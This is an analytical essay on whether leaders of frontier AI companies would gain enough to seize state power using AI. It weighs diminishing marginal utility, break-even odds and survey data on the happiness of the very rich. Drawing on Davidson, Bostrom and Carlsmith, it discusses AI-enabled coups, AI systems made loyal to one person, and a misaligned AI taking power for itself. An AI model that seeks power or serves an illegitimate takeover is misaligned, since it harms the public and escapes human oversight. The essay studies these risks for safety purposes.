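# Would AI lab leaders gain enough from seizing power? Diminishing returns to wealth and the motives money cannot satisfy

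## The claim that AI lab leaders have too little to gain

A handful of people run the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Some researchers worry that one of these leaders might use such systems to take control of a country. A common answer, the argument from wealth, is that the leaders are already so rich and live so well that they would gain very little from seizing power and could lose a great deal. The argument concerns only whether a founder, chief executive or controlling shareholder would want to seize power if they had the chance.

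Here, seizing power means taking control of a state, or of decisions that belong to the public, by illegitimate means with the help of AI. Winning an election, lobbying and getting very rich do not count. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all of their work would remove the need for their consent, so a small group, perhaps a single person, could take over even an established democracy. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence, a level that the systems of April 2025 had not reached.

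*AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely perpetrators. It includes company leaders partly because few firms can afford frontier development, and rising costs may leave fewer still. A chief executive can also demand access that others in the firm lack, and as AI takes over the research, fewer employees remain who might notice something wrong or object to it. Tom Davidson, a co-author, does not think a company leader would find a coup easy. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he points out that a president could act openly and claim legal authority, whereas a company would have to hide what it was doing, possibly for years, without knowing in advance whether it could.

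An argument that AI lab leaders in general might want more power is not evidence that any named person plans to seize it, since people have motives for many things they will never do. Nathan Labenz, introducing another interview with Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, reports that Davidson does not believe anyone at the leading companies is planning a coup. Labenz also reports that Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup, by anyone, at roughly 10 percent over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent without AI.

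### Who the leaders are

Published estimates of the largest fortunes change by tens of billions of dollars as share prices move, but the argument from wealth depends only on the order of magnitude.

| Leader | Company | Main source of wealth | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI | Shares in SpaceX and Tesla | Hundreds of billions of dollars at least |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Shares in Meta | More than $100 billion |
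| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet, the parent of Google | Shares in Alphabet | More than $100 billion each |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | A co-founder's stake in Anthropic | Probably tens of billions |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Investments outside OpenAI | Billions |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014, then pay and shares | Not public, probably the smallest here |

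Altman is an exception. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so his own fortune was only weakly tied to the company's success. This could mean that he was content with what he had, but it could equally mean that he values the job for something other than money, which would weaken an argument that measures the leaders' prospects in money. A small shareholding also doesn't always mean little power, since voting control can be separate from the right to profits.

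### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. More money adds almost nothing to a leader's welfare.
2. People pursue things roughly in proportion to what these add to their welfare.
3. A seizure of power would bring a leader mainly more of what money buys.
4. Failure would cost a leader a very good life.

The conclusion is that an attempt is not worth it.

Premise 1 rests on diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that each further dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Someone with $10 billion already has the houses, the doctors and the free time, so another $10 billion changes very little. Premise 1 is only about welfare, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect welfare to what a person will do. A collector may keep buying long after the purchases have stopped giving much pleasure. If lab leaders are like that collector, premise 1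 could be true and still be of little use in predicting their conduct.

Much of the argument depends on premise 3. A government makes laws, commands an army and decides who goes to prison, and no private fortune can buy those powers outright. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. So even the richest leader in the table holds only a small part of the world's resources and has no formal authority over the rest. That authority would be something new to a leader rather than more of what they already own, though whether they would value it is a separate question.

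Premise 4 concerns the risk of prison, disgrace and death. History partly supports it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, says that about 400 coups have been attempted and about half of them succeeded. Most were military coups outside mature democracies, so they are a poor guide to the odds for a chief executive in California. They do show that people attempt coups even when their odds of success are no better than even.

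Besides its four stated premises, the argument assumes that failure is reasonably likely. Suppose success would make a leader's life 1 percent better and failure would ruin it completely. The attempt then makes sense only if success is about 99 percent certain. The argument from wealth is strong because this standard is hard to meet. But the small size of the gain would not deter a leader who believed a plan could hardly fail. The standard also depends heavily on premise 3. If ruling a country would add as much value for a leader as everything in their present position, even odds would be enough.

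### Where the argument appears

Nobody seems to have defended all four premises in a finished paper. People make the argument in interviews and comment threads, usually in a sentence or two during a dispute about something else.

The most direct version of this claim comes from a comment under *on owning galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about whether today's property rights would survive the arrival of superhuman AI. The commenter appears to be the blogger Scott Alexander, judging by how the essay's author replies. Alexander argued that AI would probably go on following its developer's published rules, because anyone who wanted to make it serve one person would have to get past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. He added that Altman would need to be megalomaniacal at the 99.99999th percentile to risk prison "rather than just accepting trillionairehood", and that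 he was already assuming the 99.99th. The percentiles are rhetorical, but taken literally, they mean Alexander grants that a leader may crave power to a degree found in one person in ten thousand, and thinks the risk would appeal only to someone a thousand times rarer.

An unnamed participant disputed premise 3, arguing that being a trillionaire is nothing compared to being "King of the Lightcone", the ruler of every part of the universe that humanity could ever reach, and asked why we should assume Altman would not much prefer that. Someone else doubted premise 4 and asked whether the scheme would be a crime. A participant who disclaimed any legal training answered that a secret plan with a real chance of working might amount to conspiracy to commit treason. Alexander replied that OpenAI's earlier alignment teams had quit, criticised Altman and founded competitors, which suggests that the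 staff would not follow him into a coup. That is a fair point about whether a leader could seize power, but it doesn't answer the objection about how much he would gain.

A passage quoted later in the same discussion makes the objection harder to dismiss. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, describes a future in which billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny circle of people who control the AI systems. Alexander's side cited the passage to show that money would still exist. But in that future wealth does not bring control, and a leader cannot buy a way into the circle, so Premise 3 fails for anyone who wants what its members have.

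Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Davidson that he was looking for reasons for hope and found one in risk aversion. He said the heads of AI labs seem from the outside to have "relatively cushy lives", though he had never spoken to Altman or Hassabis. His example was a leader who has trained an AI system to be loyal to them personally and is 95 percent confident that it has no hidden aims. That leaves a 1-in-20 chance that the system takes power for itself and the leader loses everything along with the rest of humanity. Filan thought someone with a pleasant life ought to turn down that gamble.

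Davidson did not dispute that the leaders' lives are pleasant, but he asked how much risk the seizure would add. He argued that a company releasing a powerful system has already accepted some chance, whether 5 percent or 0.5 percent, that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Making the system loyal to one person need not raise that chance much. Filan answered that in a coup the leader would also spread the system more widely and give it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he had not thought of, and agreed that real worry about misalignment would make a leader hesitate. But he expected companies to deploy their systems everywhere anyway, and Filan conceded that a somewhat wider release would probably not be decisive.

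By then both men had stopped discussing the leader's comfortable life and were arguing about marginal risk, which is the right quantity. If ordinary business already exposes a leader to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a seizure raises it to 6, the seizure adds one percentage point. Premise 4 has to be read throughout as comparing an attempt with the leader's present position, including its dangers. That position may be less safe than it looks if a rival could seize power first. Filan's version is also narrower than the argument from wealth. It depends on a particular technical danger, would weaken as methods for checking AI systems improved, and does not address what the leader would gain.

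An older exchange, on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about people in general. On 30 April 2024 Vasco Grilo posted a link to Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), which argues that an AI trained to imitate humans would be unlikely to take control of humanity, partly because no human ever has. Matthew Barnett objected that no human has ever been able to. Grilo replied the next day with diminishing returns. Give a random person $10 million, he wrote, and they will have little desire to run risks in order to reach $10 trillion. They would do better for themselves and their families by putting the money in index funds. (He equated the two sums with 0.01 percent and 10 percent of global resources. The first figure is a slip, and the jump is a millionfold, which if anything helps his case.)

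Barnett agreed that people experience diminishing returns and that this makes very large risks unattractive. But he rejected the inference from history, because people who lack an ability give us no information about whether they would use it. When Grilo restated the claim to say that very few people want to acquire $10 trillion without the broad agreement of others, Barnett flatly disagreed. He wrote that the share who would take it might be under half, but that he would be surprised if it were under 10 percent and very surprised if it were under 1 percent.

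Neither offered data, and they were not quite answering the same question. Barnett specified that the takers could spend the money and would suffer no penalty for how they got it, which sets premise 4 aside. Grilo's original example was all about risk. Both could be right, since many people might accept a vast fortune that carried no danger, but few might gamble a comfortable life for it. Even so, Barnett's lower figures matter more than they seem to. If 10 percent of people would take the money on his terms, the chance that a group of seven drawn at random includes at least one taker is about 52 percent. If 1 percent would, the chance is about 7 percent. The founders of AI companies are not a random draw. They pursued large ambitions and took large risks, so the share of takers among them is probably higher, though they also have far more than $10 million to lose.

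Grilo also made a remark that fits poorly with his own side's argument. He was confident that almost nobody who gained control of humanity would want it extinct, because a desire for praise is a major reason people like power, and extinction would leave no one to praise them. He may well be right about extinction, but an index fund doesn't provide praise, so a person who wants power for the praise has a reason to keep seeking it that premise 1 does not address.

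In a conversation for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested to Davidson that people who grew up in countries like the United States or Britain, and who went into business or ordinary politics, may not be the sort to attempt a forcible takeover. Davidson thought this had some validity but was not fully convinced. He argued that business leaders' apparent lack of interest now is weak evidence of how they would think if a takeover became feasible, because while it is impossible, thinking about it can only harm them if others notice. He also does not expect anyone to weigh a coup against a comfortable life. He expects someone who already has a good deal of power to want more influence in order to achieve more, and to keep enlarging it one step at a time. Only very late might that person find a nearly foolproof way to take control, at a moment when the government appears to be doing great damage.

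In the argument from wealth, a contented person turns down a single large gamble. Davidson instead describes a series of steps. The early ones carry little risk and are mostly legal, and by the last one the danger of failure, which was the main deterrent, has become small. Wiblin added that by then such a person would have a story in which the power was for everyone's good.

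## Diminishing marginal utility and the decision to gamble on power

Economists' standard way to work out whether a gamble is worth taking goes back to Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). Bernoulli argued that the value of a risk depends on utility, meaning how much good each outcome would do the particular person who faces it. A poor man generally gets more utility from a given gain than a rich man does. This is called diminishing marginal utility, and premise 1 of the argument from wealth rests on it.

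Bernoulli also gave an exception. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value the second 2,000 more highly than a poorer man would, because they buy something that his existing fortune cannot. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that political power would not similarly give lab leaders something they want that their existing wealth cannot buy.

### A formula for the falling value of money

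Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. It follows that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling adds the same amount, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Economists now treat this as one case of a more general formula, known as constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), if η is not 1

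u(x) = ln x, if η = 1

Here x is wealth and η (eta) is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra money falls as wealth grows. One more dollar adds x^(−η) of utility. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich, and if η is 2, a hundredth as much. "Constant" means that η is the same at every level of wealth, a convenient assumption that could easily be false.

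When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. As wealth grows, x^(1−η) shrinks towards zero and u(x) approaches 1/(η − 1) without reaching it. At η = 1.5, someone with $10 billion has already covered 99.7 percent of the distance between the utility of $100,000 and the ceiling, so no fortune could add more than the last 0.3 percent. This is not quite satiation, since each dollar still adds something. When η is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and a large enough increase in wealth can always match any earlier gain in utility.

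### The break-even probability

A leader who declines to seize power keeps present wealth W, with utility u(W). One who tries ends up with S after a success and F after a failure. If p is the chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of p × u(S) + (1 − p) × u(F). Setting this equal to u(W) and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = [u(W) − u(F)] / [u(S) − u(F)]

The numerator is the loss from failure, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. In the earlier example, success makes a life 1 percent better and failure ruins it, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1.01, or about 99 percent.

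Suppose that W is $10 billion, F is $100,000, and S is $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. With logarithmic utility, falling from W to F lowers utility by ln(100,000), or 11.5 units, and the difference in utility between F and S is ln(1,000,000,000), or 20.7 units. Dividing the first by the second gives 56 percent. Other values of η give very different answers.

| η | Ceiling on utility? | How many times more a dollar is worth at $100,000 than at $10 billion | p* |
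|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | No | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | No | About 320 | 1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | No | 100,000 | 56% |
| 1.26 | Yes | About 2 million | 95% |
| 1.5 | Yes | About 32 million | 99.7% |
| 2 | Yes | 10 billion | 99.999% |

Nearly all of the change in the odds a leader should accept occurs between 0.5 and 1.26. At 0.5, a leader should accept odds of a hundred to one against success, but at 1.26 they should accept only a plan that fails no more than one time in twenty.

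The size of the prize matters much less than one might expect. At η = 1.5, p* would be 99.7 percent even for an infinite fortune. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that a 1 percent chance of success would be worth taking only for a prize of 10^505 dollars. Philosophers have found problems with both bounded and unbounded utility. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that "timid" ways of valuing gambles, on which a bigger prize eventually stops making up for worse odds, tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. They argue that "reckless" ways, on which a big enough prize justifies any odds, run into paradoxes once payoffs can be unbounded or infinite. For money, at any η of 1 or more, the paradoxes of recklessness arise only with sums far larger than any real fortune. They are more pressing for someone who cares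 about outcomes on the scale of the whole future.

### What the estimates of η can support

*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) contains the best-known estimate from survey data. It uses six large surveys, covering over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, in which people reported their income and rated their happiness or life satisfaction. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell assumed that the ratings reflect utility plus random error, controlled for age, sex, education, marriage and employment, and estimated the η that best fit the data. The surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. They also tested whether people give ratings that are too close together near the top of the scale, which would make money look less useful to the rich than it is. Correcting for this lowered the estimate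 only to 1.24.

The formula uses only ratios of wealth, so it can use an η estimated from incomes if income is proportional to wealth. An η of 1.26 gives a p* of 95 percent, and the ends of the confidence interval give 87 and 99 percent. These values support the argument from wealth.

However, the data stop far below a lab leader's income. The plot of American incomes ends near $150,000 a year, while a $10 billion fortune earning 4 percent produces $400 million a year, about 2,700 times as much. Layard and colleagues also dropped the 5 percent of people at each extreme, whose incomes were unusually high or low for someone of their background. These people's answers showed no clear relationship between income and happiness, and the researchers suspected errors in the data or untypical years. Excluding them is reasonable for a study of tax and public spending, but it leaves no evidence about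 the very rich.

The American survey gives one indirect reason to think that η exceeds 1 at the top, at least for welfare. Each one-unit increase in log income went with an increase of about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If that held all the way up, moving from $100,000 to $10 billion would add 8 points, but the average respondent was already fewer than 5 points from the top of the scale. At some point, welfare must therefore rise more slowly than log income, unless people at the top can have higher welfare than the scale can measure.

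Even a perfect measurement of this kind would be evidence mainly about premise 1, because premise 2 is about choices. Layard and colleagues try to measure utility as people experience it, and they point out that the forecasts people rely on when they choose are often wrong. They also note that estimates of η from risky choices range from 0 to 10 or higher. Contestants on one game show behaved almost as if they were indifferent to risk, while insurance buyers in another study had an η above 10.

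A later review narrows the range somewhat. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how consumption moves with asset returns. They found that publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that are statistically significant and fit the theory, had inflated the average estimate about sevenfold. After they corrected for this, the mean was about 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals.

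For the gamble in the table, that is the difference between needing slightly better than even odds and needing near certainty. Elminejad and colleagues also report that studies of stockholders find substantially lower risk aversion than studies of other people. Founders of AI companies often hold most of their wealth in the stock of a single firm, which suggests a low η. But they may keep their shares to retain control of the company, and ordinary stockholders have far less wealth than billionaires. Nobody has measured η for people with $10 billion, so the monetary version of the argument depends on a guess about its value.

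### How the size of the loss changes the answer

The break-even chance of success also depends on the leader's wealth. In the logarithmic case, it is 44 percent for a leader with $1 billion and 78 percent for one with $1 trillion. The 78 percent figure applies to a leader who expects to become a trillionaire anyway, because expected wealth counts as part of the leader's present position. Scott Alexander's remark about "trillionairehood" is sound in this respect.

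Failure might also leave a leader with more than $100,000. If a failed attempt cost the leader the job and nine-tenths of the fortune, leaving $1 billion, the threshold would drop to 20 percent with logarithmic utility and 69 percent at η = 1.5. The formula is also unrealistic when failure leaves almost nothing. At any η of 1 or more, having nothing has infinitely negative utility, so p* approaches 100 percent as F approaches zero. People accept small risks of death whenever they drive, so they cannot actually weigh the worst outcomes this way.

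Many people give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size, about twice as much according to another review cited by Elminejad and colleagues. Doubling the weight of the loss raises the threshold under logarithmic utility from 56 to 71 percent, which strengthens the argument from wealth.

Diminishing returns strongly deter people from staking a whole fortune at once, but barely deter them from making a series of small, favourable bets. They therefore offer much less protection against the step-by-step route to power that Davidson expects. Suppose a step would double a $10 billion fortune if it worked and cost a tenth of it if it failed. The break-even probability of success is 13 percent with logarithmic utility and only 16 percent at η = 1.5. Diminishing returns would become a serious deterrent again only at a step that put the whole fortune at risk and could easily fail.

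### Gains and losses that are not money

A leader could also win or lose things other than money. Let V stand for the non-monetary gain from success and L for the non-monetary loss from failure, such as prison or disgrace, both in the same units as u. With logarithmic utility, failure costs 11.5 units of money's worth and success adds ln(10,000), or 9.2, so the break-even probability becomes:

p* = (11.5 + L) / (11.5 + L + 9.2 + V)

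One unit is worth as much as multiplying one's wealth by about 2.7, so a V of 20 is worth nearly as much as going from $100,000 to $100 trillion. If V is 20 and L is 0, p* falls from 56 to 28 percent. If L is also 20, p* rises back to 52 percent. With V still at 20, L would have to be about 250 to raise p* to 90 percent. These figures are illustrative, since no one has estimated V or L for a lab leader.

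A high η makes V more important because extra money then adds little utility. At η = 1.5, rising from $10 billion to $100 trillion adds only 0.3 percent as much utility as falling to $100,000 would remove. If V were a tenth as large as that loss, p* would drop from 99.7 to 91 percent, and if V were equally large, p* would drop to 50 percent. So if the value of money falls steeply, a leader would not gamble for money, but whether the leader would gamble for something else depends almost entirely on V and L.

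V counts only what the leader's present position cannot supply, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose that ruling a country would give a leader 30 units of satisfaction from influence, and that running a frontier AI company already gives them 25. V is then 5. If a failed attempt would also end the leader's career, the existing 25 units are at stake and belong in L, and the threshold is 72 percent. Setting V at 30 and L at 0 would mistakenly put it at 23 percent. A leader who loves influence may therefore have more reason than an indifferent one to leave things as they are, provided that the job already supplies most of the influence they want.

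The same correction applies to any other non-monetary motive, but its size varies because a leader already has a great deal of fame but no authority to make laws. Some motives do not fit neatly into a fixed V. For instance, if a person's utility depends on their rank among rivals, a rival's success lowers the value of W.

### Why people and states decline such gambles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed diminishing returns and the seizure of power in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered a project with a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He asked whether the project would use that lead to form a singleton, a single agency able to settle all major global decisions, or hold back.

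Bostrom's first reason why humans might hold back was about utility. He wrote that a person will typically not stake all their capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. "For individuals and governments," he wrote, "there are diminishing returns to most resources." He added that the same need not hold for an AI, which might therefore be more willing to take a risky course towards control of the world.

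Bostrom's examples are convincing, but they support a weaker claim than the argument from wealth requires. Both bets are fair in money terms, since a 50 percent chance of twice as much and a 10 percent chance of ten times as much each leave the average unchanged. Anyone with an η above 0 would refuse them. But a person with an η of 0.5 would still accept a 2 percent chance of success in the gamble for $100 trillion, where the prize is 10,000 times what the leader already has. The size of η did not matter for Bostrom's purpose, which was to explain why humans are more cautious than some machines might be.

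He also drew on the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them to establish world government by force. Grace (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant thought that, because of risk aversion, the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50 percent chance of global hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction.

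That seems right, but the country was already the world's largest economy, and the whole world economy was only a few times larger than its own. A lab leader holds a far smaller share, so the possible gain is proportionally much larger. Bostrom also attributed the restraint to the almost unthinkable moral, economic and human harm that conquest by nuclear war would have caused. He added that a first strike would be much more tempting if one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

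Another of his reasons is that conspirators could later be excluded themselves. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can take power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on, so everyone in the group has a reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom noted that a single unified AI would not have this problem. A leader who relied on loyal AI systems instead of human accomplices would also largely avoid it, which would raise the chance of success without changing the leader's preferences.

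Bostrom also observed that people often seem to do what fits their position in society or their idea of who they are, without trying to maximise anything. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) makes the related point that exactly maximising utility would take more computation than any physical agent can manage, so humans at best approximate it. Someone who thinks of themselves as a scientist or a company builder may never work out whether their chance of success exceeds p*. Such a person would refrain for reasons unrelated to their wealth, which supports the conclusion of the argument from wealth more than the argument itself.

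### The best benign alternative

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the same comparison in more detail in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The paper is about AI systems that might try to take over the world, but its framework applies to any agent that weighs its options, including the people who run AI companies. Carlsmith compares the agent's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no takeover, and lists five factors that decide between them.

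| Factor in Carlsmith's framework | What it means | Counterpart for a lab leader |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How good the best benign alternative is | The present position, u(W) |
| Ambition | How much the agent values the state of having taken over | u(S) plus V |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Reluctance to lie, break the law or hurt people |
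| Success probability | Its own estimate of the odds | p |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | The fall to F, plus L |

The break-even formula above leaves out inhibition, because V and L each depend on the outcome. A leader would have to deceive colleagues and perhaps threaten or kill people even if the attempt succeeded, so the leader's aversion to these acts has to be subtracted from V. For a decent person, this aversion could be strong enough to make the gain negative, and then even certain success would not make the attempt worthwhile. The argument from wealth omits inhibition, although it may be the most common reason why people do not seize power.

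In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the framework with a human case. An employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under a false name. Her ambition is therefore how much she wants $10 million to spend in that situation, which may be much less than she would want it at home. A leader's S needs a similar discount. A hundred trillion dollars is worth less to someone who has overthrown a government, and who must guard against everyone with a reason to reverse the takeover, than the same sum held safely. Carlsmith's earlier essay compares being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons to rule it.

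Lab leaders and AIs also differ in how good their benign alternatives are. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that an AI of intermediate ability would place a value very close to zero on its best benign alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. Such an AI would have little to lose. A lab leader's best benign alternative is among the best that any human has had, and it includes the prospect of lawfully gaining much more influence. Matthew Barnett, replying to Carlsmith, argued that taking power unlawfully or destructively has inherent drawbacks. A leader who can get most of what they want by winning contracts and customers has less reason to accept them.

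Carlsmith thinks the classic case for worrying about AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Under that assumption, aversion to failure stops mattering because failure is so unlikely, and inhibitions matter less because the AI can probably find a route that doesn't violate them. Even slight ambition is then enough to motivate an attempt. The same reasoning applies to a leader with sufficiently capable and loyal AI. At η = 1.5, a plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success clears the 99.7 percent threshold on money alone, even if V is zero. If the chance were only 90 percent, the same leader would need a V of at least about a ninth of everything they would lose by failing.

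## Life satisfaction among the very rich

The estimates of η that support premise 1 come from people on ordinary incomes. Asking rich people how satisfied they are with their lives is a more direct test of whether more money would add to a lab leader's welfare. Researchers have done this only a few times, nearly always with people worth millions rather than billions.

### A plateau and diminishing returns

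In a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, Americans reported how they had felt the day before and rated their lives as a whole. Above about $75,000 a year, people with higher incomes reported no better day-to-day feelings, but ratings of life as a whole kept rising with income. The plateau, or satiation, in day-to-day feelings is the source of the popular claim that money stops buying happiness at that income.

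Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in people's feelings or their life satisfaction. He signalled 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments, collected 1.7 million reports of how they felt, and asked about half of them to rate their life satisfaction too. Both measures rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, and for feelings the slope was almost the same above $80,000 as below it. He thinks Kahneman and Deaton had found a plateau because they used yes-or-no questions. Over 70 percent of the answers from even the poorest group were already as positive as the scale allowed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and the psychologist Barbara Mellers (2023) agreed that those questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness.

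Happiness can rise with income without reaching a plateau and still show diminishing returns. When it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, so each extra dollar adds less as income grows. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, a pay rise of a given size would therefore add 100 times as much happiness among people earning $40,000 as among people earning $4 million.

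Killingsworth's result therefore doesn't undermine Premise 1 if the premise means that another billion dollars would add little to a very rich person's life satisfaction. The result challenges the premise more if it means that multiplying that person's fortune would add little, and a successful seizure of power might multiply it thousands of times.

### What rich people report

Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985), in *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, came closest to surveying people like the lab leaders. They wrote to 100 people on the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, each worth at least $125 million, or nearly $400 million in today's prices. Forty-nine returned the one-page questionnaire, as did 62 of 100 controls picked from telephone directories in the same places. The rich rated their life satisfaction at 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.70 for the controls, and said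 they were happy 77 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the controls.

That is a large difference in satisfaction, about as big as the typical spread within either group. The groups still overlapped considerably. On a separate happiness question, 37 percent of the rich scored below the control group's average. One man with an enormous self-made fortune said he could not remember ever being happy. A leader like him would have less to lose than premise 4 implies.

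Half of the rich people never replied, and those who were more satisfied with their lives may have been more likely to reply. The letters also went to couples, so some answers may have come from the spouse of the person who made the money. The rich respondents averaged 66 years old and the controls 46, although Diener and colleagues found no consistent link between age and life satisfaction within the two groups.

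*The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) covers far more people, but with much smaller fortunes. It uses two commercial surveys in 17 countries, one of 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million and one of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million. In the first, respondents rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million averaged 5.97, compared with 5.79 for those worth less than $3 million. In the second, respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those worth $10 million or more averaged 8.03, compared with 7.81 for those worth less than $2 million.

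Donnelly and colleagues conclude that wealthier millionaires are happier only above roughly $8 million or $10 million, and then only modestly. Even this may be too definite, because in the first survey people worth $15 million or more averaged 5.84, which was lower than the next group down and not clearly higher than the least wealthy group. The top groups had 246 and 194 members and no upper limit on wealth, so the data cannot show whether a billionaire differs from someone with $20 million.

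In a self-published study in July 2024, Killingsworth compared the *Forbes* group and the first group of millionaires with more than 33,000 working Americans. The wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, while people earning about $100,000 a year averaged 4.6, according to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*. CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* puts those earning about $500,000 above 5. The table adds one point to the 1985 scores so that all the scales run from 1 to 7.

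| Group | Average life satisfaction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workers earning $15,000 to $30,000 | Just above 4 | Bloomberg |
| US workers earning about $100,000 | About 4.6 | Bloomberg |
| Controls in the 1985 study | 4.70 | Diener and colleagues |
| US workers earning about $500,000 | Above 5 | CBS News |
| Worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million | 5.79 | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Worth $3 million to $7.9 million | 5.81 | Donnelly and colleagues |
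| Worth $8 million to $14.9 million | 5.97 | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Worth $15 million or more | 5.84 | Donnelly and colleagues |
| *Forbes* list, worth $125 million or more | 5.77 | Diener and colleagues |

Killingsworth presents the comparison as evidence against satiation, and the rich are much more satisfied with their lives than even high earners. Among the rich, however, satisfaction barely rises with wealth. People on the *Forbes* list were at least 40 times as wealthy as the lowest group of millionaires and reported about the same satisfaction.

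Money is also unlikely to explain the whole gap in life satisfaction between high earners and millionaires. The median income in that sample of millionaires was between $100,000 and $150,000, and over a third reported less than $50,000, yet the millionaires scored higher than Americans earning $500,000. Wealth may bring a security that a salary does not, but the groups also differed in age and country and answered slightly different questions. Killingsworth asked people how satisfied they were, from "not at all" to "extremely", whereas the millionaires rated how much they agreed that they were satisfied. People may agree with a positive statement more readily than they call themselves extremely satisfied.

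The age of the 1985 study is a smaller problem than it seems, because Killingsworth asked a very similar question some four decades later and got a similar result. The study's control group had an average income of $36,000, or roughly $110,000 today, and scored 4.70. Killingsworth found a score of 4.6 at an income of $100,000.

Two other surveys avoid the problem of wording because rich and ordinary people answered the same question. In a German household panel, according to the Berlin School of Economics, millionaires rated their lives at 8.2 out of 10, against 7.6 for the next wealthiest group. The German science news service idw says the panel includes more than 1,100 millionaires, worth about €4 million on average. Daily Herald's *The 1% are much more satisfied with their lives than everyone else* reports a January 2020 US poll in which 90 percent of people with household incomes of at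 least $500,000 were completely or very satisfied with their lives, compared with two-thirds of people in middle-income households. The rich therefore seem more satisfied than other people, but neither survey shows much about differences among the very rich.

### From $10 billion to $20 billion

Between $20,000 and $100,000 a year, Killingsworth's averages rise by roughly a quarter of a point per doubling. If wealth followed the same pattern at every level, going from $10 billion to $20 billion would add a quarter of a point, as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Each extra dollar would add one hundred-thousandth as much for the billionaire as for the person starting with $100,000.

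But if this pattern continued, satisfaction would exceed the top of the scale long before $10 billion, as with the American survey discussed earlier. So either satisfaction rises more slowly among the very rich or the scale doesn't capture the rise.

The millionaires' scores suggest that life satisfaction rises more slowly. In the first of the two surveys, people worth $15 million or more scored only 0.05 points higher than those worth less than $3 million. Their wealth was at least nearly three doublings higher, so the gain was at most about 0.02 points per doubling. Sampling error could hide a slope of 0.08, but is very unlikely to hide one of 0.25. The scale may partly explain the small difference, because with an average of 5.8 out of 7, many people had already answered 6 or 7 and had little room to go higher.

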